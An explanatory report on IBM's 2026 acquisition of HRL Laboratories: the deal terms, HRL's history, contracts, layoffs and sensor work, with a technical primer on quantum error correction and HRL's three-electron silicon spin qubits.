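# IBM's acquisition of HRL Laboratories for quantum computing

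## The purchase and the basics of quantum computing

IBM bought HRL Laboratories, a research company in Malibu, California, from Boeing and General Motors in the summer of 2026. HRL's work includes sensors, communications electronics and new materials, but IBM wanted the company mainly for its quantum processors, according to SiliconANGLE's *IBM acquires quantum computing research lab HRL* (2026). A quantum computer calculates with physical systems that follow the rules of quantum mechanics, and for certain problems it should need far fewer steps than an ordinary computer. IBM builds its quantum computers from small superconducting circuits, while HRL builds a kind that stores information in the spins of electrons in silicon.

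IBM signed the agreement to buy HRL Laboratories on 23 July 2026. IBM (2026) announced it that day and expected to complete the purchase by the end of the third quarter, 30 September. On 26 August, 34 days after the signing, IBM (2026) announced that the deal had closed.

### The terms of the sale

The July document was a definitive agreement, which binds the buyer and seller to complete a sale once certain conditions are met. Either side can usually drop a letter of intent, which often comes earlier in a negotiation. Ownership does not change hands until the closing. BTW Media, a small trade outlet, noted in July that IBM had a contractual commitment but Boeing and General Motors still owned HRL. Not all coverage made this distinction. Pacific Coast Business Times' *IBM purchases HRL Labs for undisclosed amount* (2026) appeared on 1 August, more than three weeks before the sale closed.

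IBM said the deal was subject to customary closing conditions and regulatory approvals, but did not name the regulators. HRL Laboratories wrote on its website that the agreement "starts the regulatory review process". For a sizeable purchase in the United States, that process normally includes an antitrust filing with the federal government and a 30-day wait before the parties may close. The deal closed 34 days after signing, only slightly longer than one waiting period, which suggests that no regulator raised a serious objection.

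IBM did not disclose the price at the signing or the closing. IBM (2026) reported spending $10.5 billion on acquisitions from the start of the year to 30 June, and IBM (2026) reported in its third-quarter results that the total had reached $11.4 billion by 30 September. The difference of about $0.9 billion covers every deal IBM paid for in those three months, so it is a rough ceiling on the cash IBM had paid for HRL by the end of September. The actual amount could be higher if HRL held a lot of cash, because companies usually subtract an acquired company's cash from such totals. The ceiling also excludes any payment that IBM deferred.

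The cost of a purchase also shows up in goodwill, the part of the price that exceeds the value of the assets the buyer can identify, such as equipment and patents. IBM (2026) reported $74.6 billion of goodwill in its accounts to 30 June, the last before it owned HRL. Only $4.4 billion of that belonged to its infrastructure segment. IBM had added $7.2 billion of goodwill in the first half of the year, mostly through its purchase of the software company Confluent. These figures include nothing from HRL, so they serve as a baseline.

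Boeing and General Motors will continue working with IBM and HRL on quantum applications and advanced technology. This is the vaguest of the published terms. As BTW Media noted in July, IBM gave no purchasing commitments or minimum amount of work, so the arrangement could be anything from a funded research programme to an expression of goodwill.

IBM has also said little publicly about HRL's place in the company. Its completion announcement kept the name HRL and described "IBM and HRL" as partners of the former owners, but it did not state who would run the laboratory, how many people had come with it or which part of IBM it would report to. Jay Gambetta, the director of IBM Research, spoke for IBM when it announced the deal, and IBM Research's *A brief history of HRL Laboratories*, published on the day of the signing, closed by welcoming HRL to the team. Both suggest that HRL will report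 to the research division. In August, GovCon Wire's *IBM Closes HRL Laboratories Purchase* still called Rob Vasquez HRL's president and chief executive, but it was repeating a statement he had made in July. The only concrete change IBM has described is that HRL's chip production would move from California to an IBM facility in New York in the near term, which Quartz (2026) reported from an interview Gambetta gave to Reuters.

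### Qubits and gates

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each of which is either 0 or 1. The basic unit of a quantum computer is the qubit, a physical system with two states that physicists also label 0 and 1. A qubit can be in either state, and it can also be in a combination of the two, called a superposition:

α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where |α|² + |β|² = 1

The numbers α and β are called amplitudes, and nobody can measure them directly. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |α|² or 1 with probability |β|², and it destroys the superposition.

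A qubit differs from a coin that has not landed yet because its amplitudes, unlike probabilities, can be negative or complex and can therefore cancel. If one qubit has both amplitudes equal to 1/√2 and another has amplitudes 1/√2 and −1/√2, measuring either gives 0 half the time and 1 half the time. Yet a simple operation turns the first into a state that always gives 0 when measured, and the second into a state that always gives 1. The sign, or more generally the phase, therefore carries information that a direct measurement does not reveal.

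Describing several qubits together takes one amplitude for every possible string of bits. Two qubits have four (for 00, 01, 10 and 11), and n qubits have 2ⁿ. A chip that IBM introduced in 2025 has 120 qubits, which means more than 10³⁶ amplitudes, far too many for any ordinary computer to store. But measuring 120 qubits returns only 120 bits, so a quantum computer does not try every answer at once in any useful way. The designer of a quantum algorithm has to arrange the steps so that the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers add up. Researchers know how to do this for some problems, such as simulating molecules and factoring large numbers, but they know of no large gain for many others.

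The steps are called gates, and each is a controlled operation on one or two qubits. In the laboratory, a gate is usually an electrical or microwave pulse with a precise shape and length. The standard two-qubit gate is the CNOT, which flips the second qubit if the first is 1 and leaves it unchanged if the first is 0. Suppose the first qubit is in an equal superposition and the second is 0. After a CNOT, the pair is in an equal superposition of 00 and 11. Measuring either qubit now gives a random result, but the two results always agree. The qubits are entangled, and without entanglement a quantum computer can't be much faster than an ordinary one. Single-qubit gates and the CNOT are enough to build any quantum computation.

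### Errors, and why one good qubit takes many

A pulse that is slightly too long leaves the qubit in slightly the wrong state. A stray electric or magnetic field shifts an idle qubit's phase. The gate error is the average error that one operation introduces, and hardware groups compare this figure most often. Two-qubit gates usually have the highest error, so their error matters most.

Small gate errors add up quickly. If each gate fails independently with probability p, a computation of N gates runs without any failure with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. When p is one in a thousand, a good figure for a two-qubit gate, a computation of a hundred gates runs without failure 90% of the time, one of a thousand gates 37% of the time, and one of ten thousand gates less than 0.01% of the time. Starling, the large machine that IBM plans for 2029, is supposed to perform 100 million operations, and nobody expects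 to reach that through better pulses alone.

The solution is error correction, which is easiest to explain with ordinary bits. A computer can store 0 as 000 and 1 as 111, then read the value by majority vote. If each bit flips independently with probability p, the vote fails only when at least two of the three flip, which has probability 3p² − 2p³. For p = 1%, that is about 0.03%, roughly one-thirtieth of the error rate of a single bit.

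This is harder with qubits for two reasons. An unknown quantum state cannot be copied, so the code cannot store three copies of α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. Measuring the qubits to take a vote would also destroy the superposition that the code is meant to protect.

The quantum repetition code gets around both problems. It uses CNOTs to spread the state over three entangled qubits, as α|000⟩ + β|111⟩. The qubits are not copies of the original, because none of them holds the state on its own. The machine then checks only whether neighbouring qubits match, by linking each pair to a spare qubit with CNOTs and measuring the spare. All neighbours match in both 000 and 111, so the checks give no information about α and β. If one of the three qubits has flipped, the two checks show which one.

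| Qubits 1 and 2 | Qubits 2 and 3 | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| agree | agree | no error |
| differ | agree | qubit 1 flipped |
| differ | differ | qubit 2 flipped |
| agree | differ | qubit 3 flipped |

The pattern of results from these checks is called the syndrome, and repeating the checks throughout a computation is called syndrome extraction. A code with only two qubits has a single check, which can show that an error occurred but not which qubit to repair, so the run has to be discarded and restarted. Small demonstrations often achieve only this error detection, which is weaker than error correction.

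Qubits are prone to both flips between 0 and 1 and phase errors, which turn a plus sign into a minus. The three-qubit code catches the flips but does nothing about phase errors. A repetition code can protect against either type, but a useful quantum computer needs a larger code that handles the two together.

This is where the distinction between physical and logical qubits comes in. A physical qubit is a single device on a chip. A logical qubit is one qubit's worth of information spread over several physical qubits, so that the machine can find errors and, if the code is large enough, correct them. The best-studied code for the purpose, the surface code, arranges its qubits in a square grid. A grid with d data qubits along each side needs d² of them to hold the information and another d² − 1 for the checks. A common rule of thumb for its performance is

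logical error per round ≈ 0.1 × (p / p*)^((d+1)/2)

where p is the physical error rate and p* is a threshold of roughly 1%. Above the threshold, a larger grid makes things worse, because the checks themselves consist of faulty gates and introduce more errors than they remove. Below it, every increase in d helps.

If p is 0.1%, a tenth of the threshold, the smallest useful grid (d = 3) uses 17 physical qubits and has a logical error of about 0.1%, no better than the hardware without error correction. At d = 15 the logical error falls to one in a billion, low enough for very long computations, but each logical qubit requires 449 physical qubits. If the hardware is five times worse, with p = 0.5%, reaching the same logical error takes a grid with d = 53, or about 5,600 physical qubits. A group close to the threshold can therefore greatly reduce the number of qubits it needs by modestly improving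 its gates.

Some alternatives to the surface code pack several logical qubits into one block and need fewer physical qubits for each, but they require connections between qubits that are far apart on the chip. On 30 July 2026, a week after it signed the HRL agreement, IBM (2026) announced with researchers from the University of Chicago that they had encoded 70 logical qubits using a new error correction method. Counts of logical qubits are hard to compare between experiments, because the term covers anything from a qubit whose code can only detect a single error to one that would survive for days. The goal is a fault-tolerant computer, which runs long computations reliably even though its parts make errors.

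### Why the machines are cold

IBM's and HRL's qubits both operate in refrigerators near absolute zero (0 kelvin, or −273.15 °C). According to IBM's *What are spin qubits?*, a short explainer that accompanied the July announcement, superconducting qubits operate at 0.015 kelvin and spin qubits can operate at 1 kelvin.

Superconducting qubits are kept cold mainly because heat causes errors. The two states of a qubit differ slightly in energy, and if the surroundings are warm enough to supply that energy, they will randomly flip the qubit from 0 to 1. In a typical superconducting qubit, the difference corresponds to a temperature of about 0.24 kelvin. At 0.015 kelvin, the chance of finding an idle qubit in the wrong state should be around one in ten million, although real devices do worse because stray radiation gets in. At 1 kelvin, the chance would be 44%, close to that of a coin toss. The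 circuits also have to be cold to superconduct.

The difference between 0.015 and 1 kelvin matters to engineers because a refrigerator can remove far more heat at 1 kelvin. Every wire and piece of electronics near the qubits brings in heat, so warmer qubits leave room for more of both. IBM's 1 kelvin figure is a claim about spin qubits in general and may not match the temperature of any particular HRL test.

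### Two kinds of qubit

A superconducting qubit is a small electrical circuit, made of a metal such as aluminium or niobium on a silicon chip. When it is cold enough, current flows through it without resistance. Its essential component is a Josephson junction, a very thin layer of insulator between two pieces of superconductor. Without the junction, the circuit's energy levels would be evenly spaced, and a pulse meant to lift it from the lowest level to the next would also push it to higher levels. The junction makes the spacing uneven, so a microwave pulse at the right frequency moves the circuit only between the bottom two levels, which serve as 0 and 1. Sometimes a qubit still ends up in a higher level, an error called leakage. Gates typically take well under a millionth of a second. The circuits are a few tenths of a millimetre across, which is large compared with other components on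 modern chips. All of IBM's current quantum computers use this kind of qubit, as do Google's main machines.

A spin qubit relies on electron spin, a property that makes each electron act like a tiny magnet and gives one of two results, up or down, when measured. To use it, engineers hold a single electron still in a quantum dot, a tiny region of a semiconductor chip where voltages on nearby electrodes trap the electron. HRL makes its dots in layers of silicon and silicon-germanium. When two neighbouring dots each hold an electron, a voltage pulse can lower the barrier between them so that the electrons influence each other's spin. This effect, called the exchange interaction, stops when the barrier is raised again. The simplest design would use one electron per qubit, but controlling single spins is difficult, as IBM concedes in its explainer, and HRL uses three instead. The qubits are still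 very small, with neighbouring dots only about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre apart, and manufacturers can make them with much the same tools as ordinary computer chips. However, the technology is less developed. The processor that HRL described in *Nature* in July 2026 has up to 18 qubits, compared with 120 on IBM's chip of the year before.

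## HRL before the sale: owners, research and government contracts

HRL began as the research laboratory of Hughes Aircraft, Howard Hughes's company, which turned from aeroplanes to electronics after the Second World War. The company opened the laboratory in Culver City, California, in 1948 to work on radar displays and on microwave transmitters and receivers, and moved it to a hilltop in Malibu in 1960. That year three Hughes researchers, Theodore Maiman, Irnee D'Haenens and Charles Asawa, built the first working laser, ahead of several rival groups. The laser relied on an effect that Albert Einstein had predicted decades earlier, in which light of the right wavelength makes an excited atom release more light of the same wavelength.

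Hughes researchers also worked on optical fibres, liquid-crystal displays and ion engines for satellites. One of their less famous inventions, the self-aligned gate, matters more to a maker of silicon chips. According to IBM Research, Robert Bower used it to improve transistor manufacturing in 1965. The gate, the electrode that switches the transistor on and off, also acts as a stencil for the regions on either side of it, so the parts line up without a separate, less accurate step. Chipmakers still use the idea.

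### From one owner to three, and back to two

Hughes Aircraft belonged to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a charity, until General Motors bought it in 1985 for about $5.2 billion. In 1997 General Motors sold the Hughes defence business to Raytheon and turned the laboratory into a separate company that the two firms owned jointly. HRL Laboratories (2017) dates the split to 20 December. Boeing became the third owner in 2000, when it bought the Hughes satellite business from General Motors.

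When HRL reorganised its board in 2004, its three owners, Boeing, General Motors and Raytheon, each had two seats (HRL Laboratories 2004). In 2007 Raytheon decided to sell its stake but kept research contracts with HRL. By 2026 Boeing and General Motors each held 50%, according to the aviation news site Avioradar. Some histories, including the one IBM Research published on the day of the signing, mention only General Motors and Boeing and omit Raytheon, which was a co-owner for about ten years.

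### How HRL earned its money

HRL had few products to sell for most of its history. Its main business was contract research, in which a customer pays a team to solve a particular problem. HRL's *Innovation & Development Report 2024* (2025) lists its customers as federal departments and agencies, its two owners, and some aerospace and defence firms. The report gives no revenue figures, so the share from each group is unknown.

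Most of the projects HRL chose to describe were for the government or Boeing. For Boeing it worked on electronics for the F-15 and F-18 fighters, a low-cost radar, a system for refuelling aircraft in flight and software for routing satellite traffic. The main project it named for General Motors was a robotic arm that follows speech and gestures, which was due to become a prototype factory cell in 2025. HRL was also developing navigation sensors that could go into cars, but Boeing still seems to have made more use of the laboratory than its co-owner General Motors did.

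HRL's government work included two federal contracts. The larger is with DARPA, the US Defense Department's agency for high-risk research. In January 2026 DARPA took up a $14.7 million option for a second phase, which raised the contract's total from $11.3 million to just under $26 million, according to EnvZone's *HRL Laboratories' DARPA Research Contract Reaches $26M With $14.7M Mod* (2026). HRL was to do 85% of the work in Calabasas, a few miles inland from Malibu, and finish by May 2028. The published award does not identify the project, so there is no good reason to count it as quantum research.

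DARPA committed only $4.7 million of the $26 million when it took up the option, and agencies normally release the rest in stages. Under the cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, the agency repays the contractor's allowable costs and adds a fee agreed in advance, which stays the same even if the work costs more than expected. This protects a laboratory from losing money on research that proves difficult, but it limits the profit, and the income stops when the agency stops the work.

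The second contract is smaller and definitely concerns qubits. It extends HRL's part in the Qubits for Computing Foundry, a programme that supplies quantum devices to researchers who cannot make their own. The Laboratory for Physical Sciences at the University of Maryland launched the programme with the Army Research Office, Lincoln Laboratory, Intel and HRL (Maryland Today, *New Partnership Aims to Make Key Quantum Computing Hardware Available to Researchers*). HRL provides silicon spin-qubit chips. It planned to start with working devices and later adapt them to each group's needs (HRL Laboratories, 2023), and it began delivering devices to universities and national laboratories in 2024.

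The extension is worth up to $3.1 million and runs from October 2025 to September 2027, according to HigherGov's *W911NF25CA026*, an entry in a database of federal contracts. An Army command awarded it, as another cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, after an open competition that drew one bid. The command had committed about half the money by the time of the entry. HigherGov estimates the contract pays for about nine full-time staff, or roughly $174,000 per person per year.

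At the same rate, the second phase of the DARPA contract would support about 36 people until May 2028. HRL had more than a thousand employees, so it must have relied on many contracts like these or on a few much bigger ones, and the events of early 2026 suggest that at least one was much bigger.

### The layoffs

HRL Laboratories reported a headcount of 623 in 2020, 716 in 2021, 797 in 2022, 984 in 2023 and 1,080 in 2024, an increase of 73% in four years. It then announced two rounds of job cuts within three months.

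California requires larger employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, and the state's employment department, EDD, publishes the notices. On 17 November 2025 HRL gave notice of 58 job cuts, effective 16 January 2026. On 3 February 2026 it gave notice of another 376, effective 3 April. HRL described both rounds as permanent.

| Site | Notice of November 2025 | Notice of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
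| Malibu | 34 | 258 |
| Calabasas | 4 | 50 |
| Thousand Oaks | 10 | 35 |
| Santa Monica | 0 | 21 |
| Camarillo | 3 | 4 |
| Remote staff | 7 | 8 |
| Total | 58 | 376 |

The second round of layoffs fell most heavily on Malibu, where HRL was the largest employer. Those losing their jobs there included engineers, scientists, chemical and gas handlers, support staff and a director of information systems (Burke, 2026, *HRL to lay off 376 employees, including 258 in Malibu*). HRL also warned that it might close some of its smaller sites and move the remaining staff to Malibu or another campus.

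The February cuts were due to the "anticipated termination of a government program", according to *HRL Laboratories Layoffs* on CaliforniaWarn, a website that summarises the state's layoff notices. The state's own list gives no reasons. HRL's spokeswoman, Pamela Reese, told the local newspaper Canyon News that the cause was "a significant reduction in funding" and that HRL's other programmes would continue. She did not name the programme or the agency funding it.

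It was probably neither of the contracts described above. Both run well past the layoffs, and DARPA had extended its contract only about a week before HRL sent out the February notices. They are also too small. At HigherGov's rate of $174,000 per person, work that supported 376 people would cost about $65 million a year. This estimate is crude because it applies one small research contract's rate to a whole programme, and some of those laid off were financial analysts and IT staff who may have served the entire company. But even half that would be several times what the two contracts bring in together.

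It is unclear whether HRL cut quantum staff. The job titles included chemical and gas handlers, who work in chip fabrication, but HRL's fabrication group made high-frequency circuits as well as spin qubits. In July, more than three months after the cuts took effect, Jay Gambetta of IBM called HRL's spin-qubit team the strongest in the world, Quartz reported. His remark suggests that the quantum group survived as a working team, but he was explaining IBM's decision to buy the company, and the group may still have lost people.

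The infrared sensor business, by contrast, seems to have been barely affected. HRL employed about 60 people at its Camarillo plant in 2025, according to Pacific Coast Business Times, and the two rounds of job cuts eliminated seven jobs there. Canyon News found that HRL was still advertising for an infrared test manager in Camarillo and an engineer for miniature mechanical sensors in Malibu.

The two notices covered 434 jobs, or 40% of the 2024 headcount. With no other changes since 2024, HRL would have had about 650 people after 3 April, slightly more than in 2020. The actual number could be higher or lower, because HRL was still hiring and other people will have left on their own. Either way, IBM bought a much smaller company than HRL had described in its report the year before.

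### Why Boeing and General Motors sold

Boeing and General Motors have given no reason for selling HRL. In a joint statement quoted by Avioradar, they praised HRL's record since 1948 and said "we look forward to IBM building on this legacy". Avioradar wrote that the sale would let both companies concentrate on their core businesses, but did not attribute this to either of them. Rob Vasquez, HRL's chief executive, called joining IBM "the natural next chapter", a comment on HRL's future rather than its owners' motives.

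Boeing and General Motors agreed to sell HRL less than six months after the February layoff notices, but none of the three companies has connected the sale with the layoffs. Losing a large programme may have led to the sale, because it would have left HRL with less income to cover its buildings and equipment, and the owners would have had to put in more money, shrink the laboratory further or find a buyer. They may also have been talking to buyers before the programme ended, and could have cut jobs partly to prepare HRL for a sale.

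The cost of quantum computing is another plausible motive for the sale. Boeing and General Motors don't sell computers, and turning HRL's small processors into useful machines will take years of spending on chip production. Quartz reported that IBM is investing more than $10 billion in quantum computing over five years. The two manufacturers might one day want to use a quantum computer to study materials or batteries, but they don't have to own the company that builds it.

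This does not explain why Boeing and General Motors sold all of HRL, including businesses that Boeing depends on. HRL claimed that its infrared sensors supported more than $2 billion in satellite contracts that Boeing was pursuing. Boeing may have been willing to give up its half of this specialised supplier because it expects to remain a customer. Raytheon had already shown that an owner could leave HRL and keep working with it. The vague partnership that IBM announced with the former owners may matter more to Boeing than to General Motors.

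### Infrared sensors

Besides qubits, IBM listed HRL's work in quantum sensing, materials, refrigeration, control electronics, packaging and connections between chips. Most of this work directly supports quantum computers. HRL's infrared sensors have little to do with quantum computing, but they are the part of the company most like an ordinary manufacturing business.

Warm objects give off infrared light, which the eye cannot see. A camera for it needs a focal plane array, a grid of tiny detectors that sits where the lens forms its image. Each detector is a piece of semiconductor. When it absorbs a particle of light, or photon, with enough energy, an electron breaks free and can flow as current. The minimum energy is called the band gap, and it sets the longest wavelength the detector can see:

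longest wavelength (in micrometres) ≈ 1.24 / band gap (in electronvolts)

Silicon, the material in ordinary camera sensors, has a band gap of about 1.1 electronvolts, so it cannot detect wavelengths much beyond 1.1 micrometres. Objects at room temperature emit most of their infrared light at around 10 micrometres. Detecting that light by absorption across the band gap requires a semiconductor with a gap of no more than about 0.12 electronvolts.

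In a material with a small gap, heat can also free electrons, which produce a current even in the dark that can obscure the image. Makers of long-wavelength cameras therefore usually cool the detectors. At 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, heat frees less than a thousandth as many electrons in such a material as it does at room temperature.

The detectors sit on a silicon chip called a read-out integrated circuit. Current from each detector charges a small capacitor beneath it for a fixed exposure time. The chip then measures the voltage on every capacitor, usually row by row, and sends out the values as an image. In orbit, radiation can damage this chip or add false signals. HRL tested its read-out chips under radiation in 2024 and qualified them for space missions.

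HRL sells these sensors mainly for spacecraft, with some for other defence uses. In 2025 it opened a 60,000-square-foot plant in Camarillo, which it described as a way to strengthen the American supply of infrared hardware. The plant was meant to raise its capacity from 15 large focal planes a year to more than 75. Even that is a small volume, because the parts are costly and specialised. HRL also took part in CASTLE, a $27 million programme with the Air Force Research Laboratory to improve its production methods. It saw the award as recognition that it was one of only three American companies fully able to supply such sensors for the government's space missions.

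In the early 2020s HRL also worked on curved infrared sensors. A simple lens focuses a scene onto a curved surface, so a camera with a flat sensor needs extra lenses to flatten the image. A camera whose sensor follows the curve, as the retina does, can be smaller and use fewer lenses.

### Navigation and quantum sensors

HRL's other sensors were further from the market. One was an inertial measurement unit, which tracks a vehicle's movement without satellite signals. It measures acceleration and rotation, then adds up the changes to work out speed and position, so small errors grow quickly. A constant error of one hundred-thousandth of gravitational acceleration puts the calculated position off by about 18 metres after ten minutes.

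HRL makes its version from tiny vibrating structures on a chip, which should be much cheaper than the precision instruments in aircraft. In 2024 it demonstrated the units in cars and aircraft, and it moved production of the vibrating part to larger wafers, the discs on which manufacturers make chips. It was still trying to reduce costs and develop packaging suited to mass production, so the unit remained a prototype. HRL also flew a navigation system that finds its position from the stars in daylight.

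IBM put more emphasis on quantum sensors, which it wants to develop for the life sciences, navigation and defence. These sensors measure very small effects by using the same sensitivity to stray fields that causes errors in qubits. IBM did not name a quantum sensor that HRL already sells. HRL planned to test quantum clocks and communication systems in practical settings in 2025, which suggests that this work was still at the research stage.

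The most advanced project in this area was a payload for Boeing's Q4S satellite, intended to demonstrate entanglement swapping in space. The experiment starts with two pairs of entangled photons. A joint measurement on one photon from each pair leaves the other two entangled, even though those two never interacted. Engineers hope to use this to link distant quantum devices. HRL had built and tested the optical system by early 2025, but the demonstration in orbit had not yet taken place.

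### High-frequency electronics, materials and the trusted foundry

HRL also makes circuits for radar and communications from gallium nitride, a semiconductor that withstands higher voltages than silicon, so a small chip can transmit more power. The circuits work at frequencies up to 120 gigahertz, many times higher than those of most mobile phones. The newest version has features 40 nanometres long. Boeing tested receivers made with it and found that they added very little noise to a signal, a result HRL called a record for this type of chip.

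HRL had a pilot production line for these circuits in 2024 and had given outside customers a preliminary kit for designing their own. Its next goal was level 6 on the Defense Department's ten-step scale of manufacturing readiness, roughly the point at which a company can build prototypes under realistic production conditions. The circuits were therefore closer to commercial use than the quantum sensors were, but HRL was not yet mass-producing them.

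The materials research has produced at least one consumer product. In 2011 HRL introduced a metal lattice that was among the lightest solid materials anyone had made. It later adapted its lattice designs to absorb impacts and worked with the helmet maker VICIS to put them into American football helmets. Its other recent materials projects include a coating that kills viruses and bacteria on the surfaces of commercial vehicles, and a cooling system that should reduce the power data centres use. IBM was more interested in HRL's quantum materials, which it believes could lead to better semiconductors and more sensitive sensors.

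HRL is one of 16 companies that the Defense Department has accredited as a trusted foundry, according to Defense Daily's *Boeing Divesting Stake In Joint Venture With Quantum Expertise*. The department uses accreditation to reduce the risk that someone will tamper with sensitive military chips, steal their designs or substitute counterfeits. Accreditation is valuable for HRL's gallium nitride business and other defence work, but its value to IBM's quantum plans is less clear. It covers particular facilities and services, so it would not automatically transfer with HRL's qubit production from California to New York.

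## How HRL's three-electron qubit works

HRL stores each qubit in three electrons held in a row of three quantum dots. This takes three times as many dots as a qubit made from one electron, but it lets HRL control the qubit with voltage pulses alone. Controlling a single electron's spin takes microwaves or a magnetic field that varies sharply across the chip.

### The difficulty of controlling one electron

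*Universal logic with encoded spin qubits in silicon* (Weinstein, Reed and colleagues at HRL, 2022) describes a device whose electrons occupy a layer of silicon 5 nanometres thick, between layers of silicon-germanium. Some electrodes on the chip's surface attract one electron into each dot, and others raise or lower the barriers.

A qubit made from one such electron would use spin down as 0 and spin up as 1. In a magnetic field the two have different energies, and microwaves of the matching frequency turn one into the other. *All-electrical universal control of a double quantum dot qubit in silicon MOS* (2018) gives that frequency as above 20 gigahertz, which corresponds to a field of about 0.7 tesla. In air, microwaves at 20 gigahertz have a wavelength of 1.5 centimetres, far more than the distance between dots, so a signal meant for one electron also reaches its neighbours.

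One solution is to put tiny magnets on the chip, so that each electron sits in a slightly different field and responds to its own frequency. But the magnets are hard to fit into a large array, and the control system must track the phase of every frequency. Microwave control has also tended to be slow. Fong and Wandzura (2011) estimated in *Universal Quantum Computation and Leakage Reduction in the 3-Qubit Decoherence Free Subsystem* that rotating a single spin could take a hundred times as long as an operation between two neighbouring spins. Several groups have still built accurate single-spin qubits, so these problems make the approach less convenient and harder to scale but don't rule it out.

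### The exchange interaction

HRL relies entirely on the exchange interaction between neighbouring electrons. Two electrons have four joint spin states. In one, the singlet, the spins cancel to give a total spin of 0. The other three, the triplets, have a total spin of 1.

singlet: (↑↓ − ↓↑)/√2

triplets: ↑↑, (↑↓ + ↓↑)/√2, ↓↓

When a voltage pulse lowers the barrier between two dots, the electrons begin to overlap. The Pauli exclusion principle allows a singlet pair to share the lowest energy level of one dot but forbids this to a triplet pair. The singlet pair can therefore spread out slightly more, and its energy falls below that of the triplets. The formula for the energy, or Hamiltonian, is

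H = J S₁·S₂

where S₁ and S₂ are the two spins and J is the strength of the coupling. It gives the singlet an energy of −3J/4 and each triplet +J/4, so the gap between them is J. Physicists usually quote J/h, which is J divided by Planck's constant and has the units of a frequency.

Because of this gap, the phases of the singlet and the triplets drift apart for as long as the pulse lasts. The final phase difference is

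θ = (2π/h) ∫ J dt

which is proportional to the area under a graph of J against time. Suppose the pair starts as ↑↓, an equal combination of the singlet and the middle triplet. When θ reaches π, the singlet part has changed sign relative to the triplet part, and the combination is now ↓↑. The electrons have swapped spins without changing places. A pulse with a smaller area performs a partial swap:

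U(θ) = cos(θ/2) × (no change) − i sin(θ/2) × (swap)

*Pulse-timing errors in exchange-only spin qubits* (Minato, 2026) uses this form, apart from an overall phase that has no measurable effect. At θ = π/2 the pair is halfway between ↑↓ and ↓↑, and the electrons are entangled.

If J is constant during the pulse, θ is 2π × (J/h) × the pulse's duration. A full swap in 1 nanosecond therefore requires J/h = 500 megahertz, and half a nanosecond at the same strength produces a half-swap. Between pulses, Weinstein and colleagues kept J/h below 10 kilohertz. At that strength a full swap would take at least 50 microseconds, so idle electrons have almost no effect on each other during a pulse lasting a few nanoseconds.

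The exact shape of the pulse does not matter as long as its area is right. This makes the signals much simpler than microwaves, which also need the right frequency and phase. But J is very sensitive to voltage. *Quantifying error and leakage in an encoded Si/SiGe triple-dot qubit* (Andrews, Jones and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier HRL device in which raising the pulse by 120 millivolts increased its effect more than a thousandfold.

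### Why the qubit needs three electrons

Exchange cannot change the total spin of the electrons it acts on. A pair in the state ↑↑ stays in ↑↑ however long the pulse lasts, so exchange alone cannot flip a single spin. Nor can it switch a two-electron qubit between the singlet (0) and the middle triplet (1), because those states have different total spins. That switch requires a difference in magnetic field between the two dots.

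Three electrons can combine to a total spin of 1/2 in two different ways. Electrons 1 and 2 can form a singlet, which leaves only the spin of electron 3. Or they can form a triplet that partly cancels electron 3. HRL uses the singlet version as 0 and the triplet version as 1. With electron 3 pointing up in the 0 state, they are

0 = (↑↓↑ − ↓↑↑)/√2

1 = (2↑↑↓ − ↑↓↑ − ↓↑↑)/√6

Both states have the same total spin, so exchange can turn one into the other. IBM says in its explainer that the third electron keeps the system in check. More precisely, it gives the pulses a second pair of neighbouring electrons to act on. Without that pair, the pulses could not turn a singlet on electrons 1 and 2 into a triplet.

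Three spins have 2³ = 8 possible states, and the qubit uses only half of them.

| Number of states | Electrons 1 and 2 | Total spin of all three | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | singlet | 1/2 | qubit is 0 |
| 2 | triplet | 1/2 | qubit is 1 |
| 4 | triplet | 3/2 | outside the code |

The 0 and the 1 each have two states because the trio's overall spin can point up or down. The direction doesn't affect the computation, so HRL leaves it random and doesn't have to prepare the spin of electron 3. A magnetic field that is equal at all three dots doesn't change the stored information either.

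The four states outside the code are ↑↑↑, ↓↓↓ and two equal superpositions, (↑↑↓ + ↑↓↑ + ↓↑↑)/√3 and the same state with every arrow reversed. In all four, the three spins combine to give the largest possible total spin.

To read the qubit, HRL changes the voltages so that electrons 1 and 2 can move into the same dot only if they are a singlet. A nearby sensor detects whether an electron has moved. HRL prepares a 0 in a similar way. In *Fast and high-fidelity state preparation and measurement in triple-quantum-dot spin qubits* (2021), Blumoff, Pan and colleagues report preparing a qubit in about 300 nanoseconds and measuring it in 980, with a combined error of 0.25%. Both steps are accurate, but the measurement takes hundreds of times longer than a 1-nanosecond pulse.

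### Rotating one qubit

A qubit's state can be pictured as a point on a globe, with 0 at the north pole, 1 at the south pole and the equal superpositions around the equator. Every single-qubit gate rotates this globe.

A pulse on electrons 1 and 2 changes the phase between singlet and triplet but does not convert one into the other. It turns the globe about the line through its poles, which changes the point's longitude but not its latitude. A pulse on electrons 2 and 3 turns the globe about an axis tilted 120 degrees from that line. For example, a full swap of electrons 2 and 3 turns a singlet on electrons 1 and 2 into a singlet on electrons 1 and 3. If HRL then measured electrons 1 and 2, it would find a singlet 25% of the time.

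No single pulse on electrons 2 and 3 can take the qubit further from 0 than this. Reaching 1 requires a pulse on electrons 2 and 3, then one on electrons 1 and 2 to change the longitude, then another on electrons 2 and 3. HRL can produce any rotation with at most four pulses by alternating between the pairs.

The Hadamard, a common gate, turns 0 into an equal superposition of 0 and 1. Andrews and colleagues built it from a 55-degree rotation using electrons 1 and 2, a 250-degree rotation using electrons 2 and 3, and another 55-degree rotation using electrons 1 and 2. The 24 single-qubit gates in their standard test set took an average of 2.7 pulses each. The average would have been 1.9 if the rotation axes were at right angles, so the actual angle adds about 0.8 pulses per gate.

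### Connecting two qubits

A CNOT is much harder. Two neighbouring qubits consist of six electrons in a row, and a pulse on electrons 3 and 4 couples the two qubits. This pulse preserves the total spin of all six electrons but not that of each trio, so both qubits are partly outside the code partway through the gate. The remaining pulses have to bring them back exactly while also performing the CNOT.

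The six electrons have 64 possible states. Exchange preserves their total spin, so the states fall into separate groups that never mix, which makes it easier to search for a pulse sequence. Two valid qubits together have a total spin of 0 or 1, and the sequence has to perform the same CNOT in both cases. The shortest known sequences have about twenty or more pulses, and researchers found most of them by computer.

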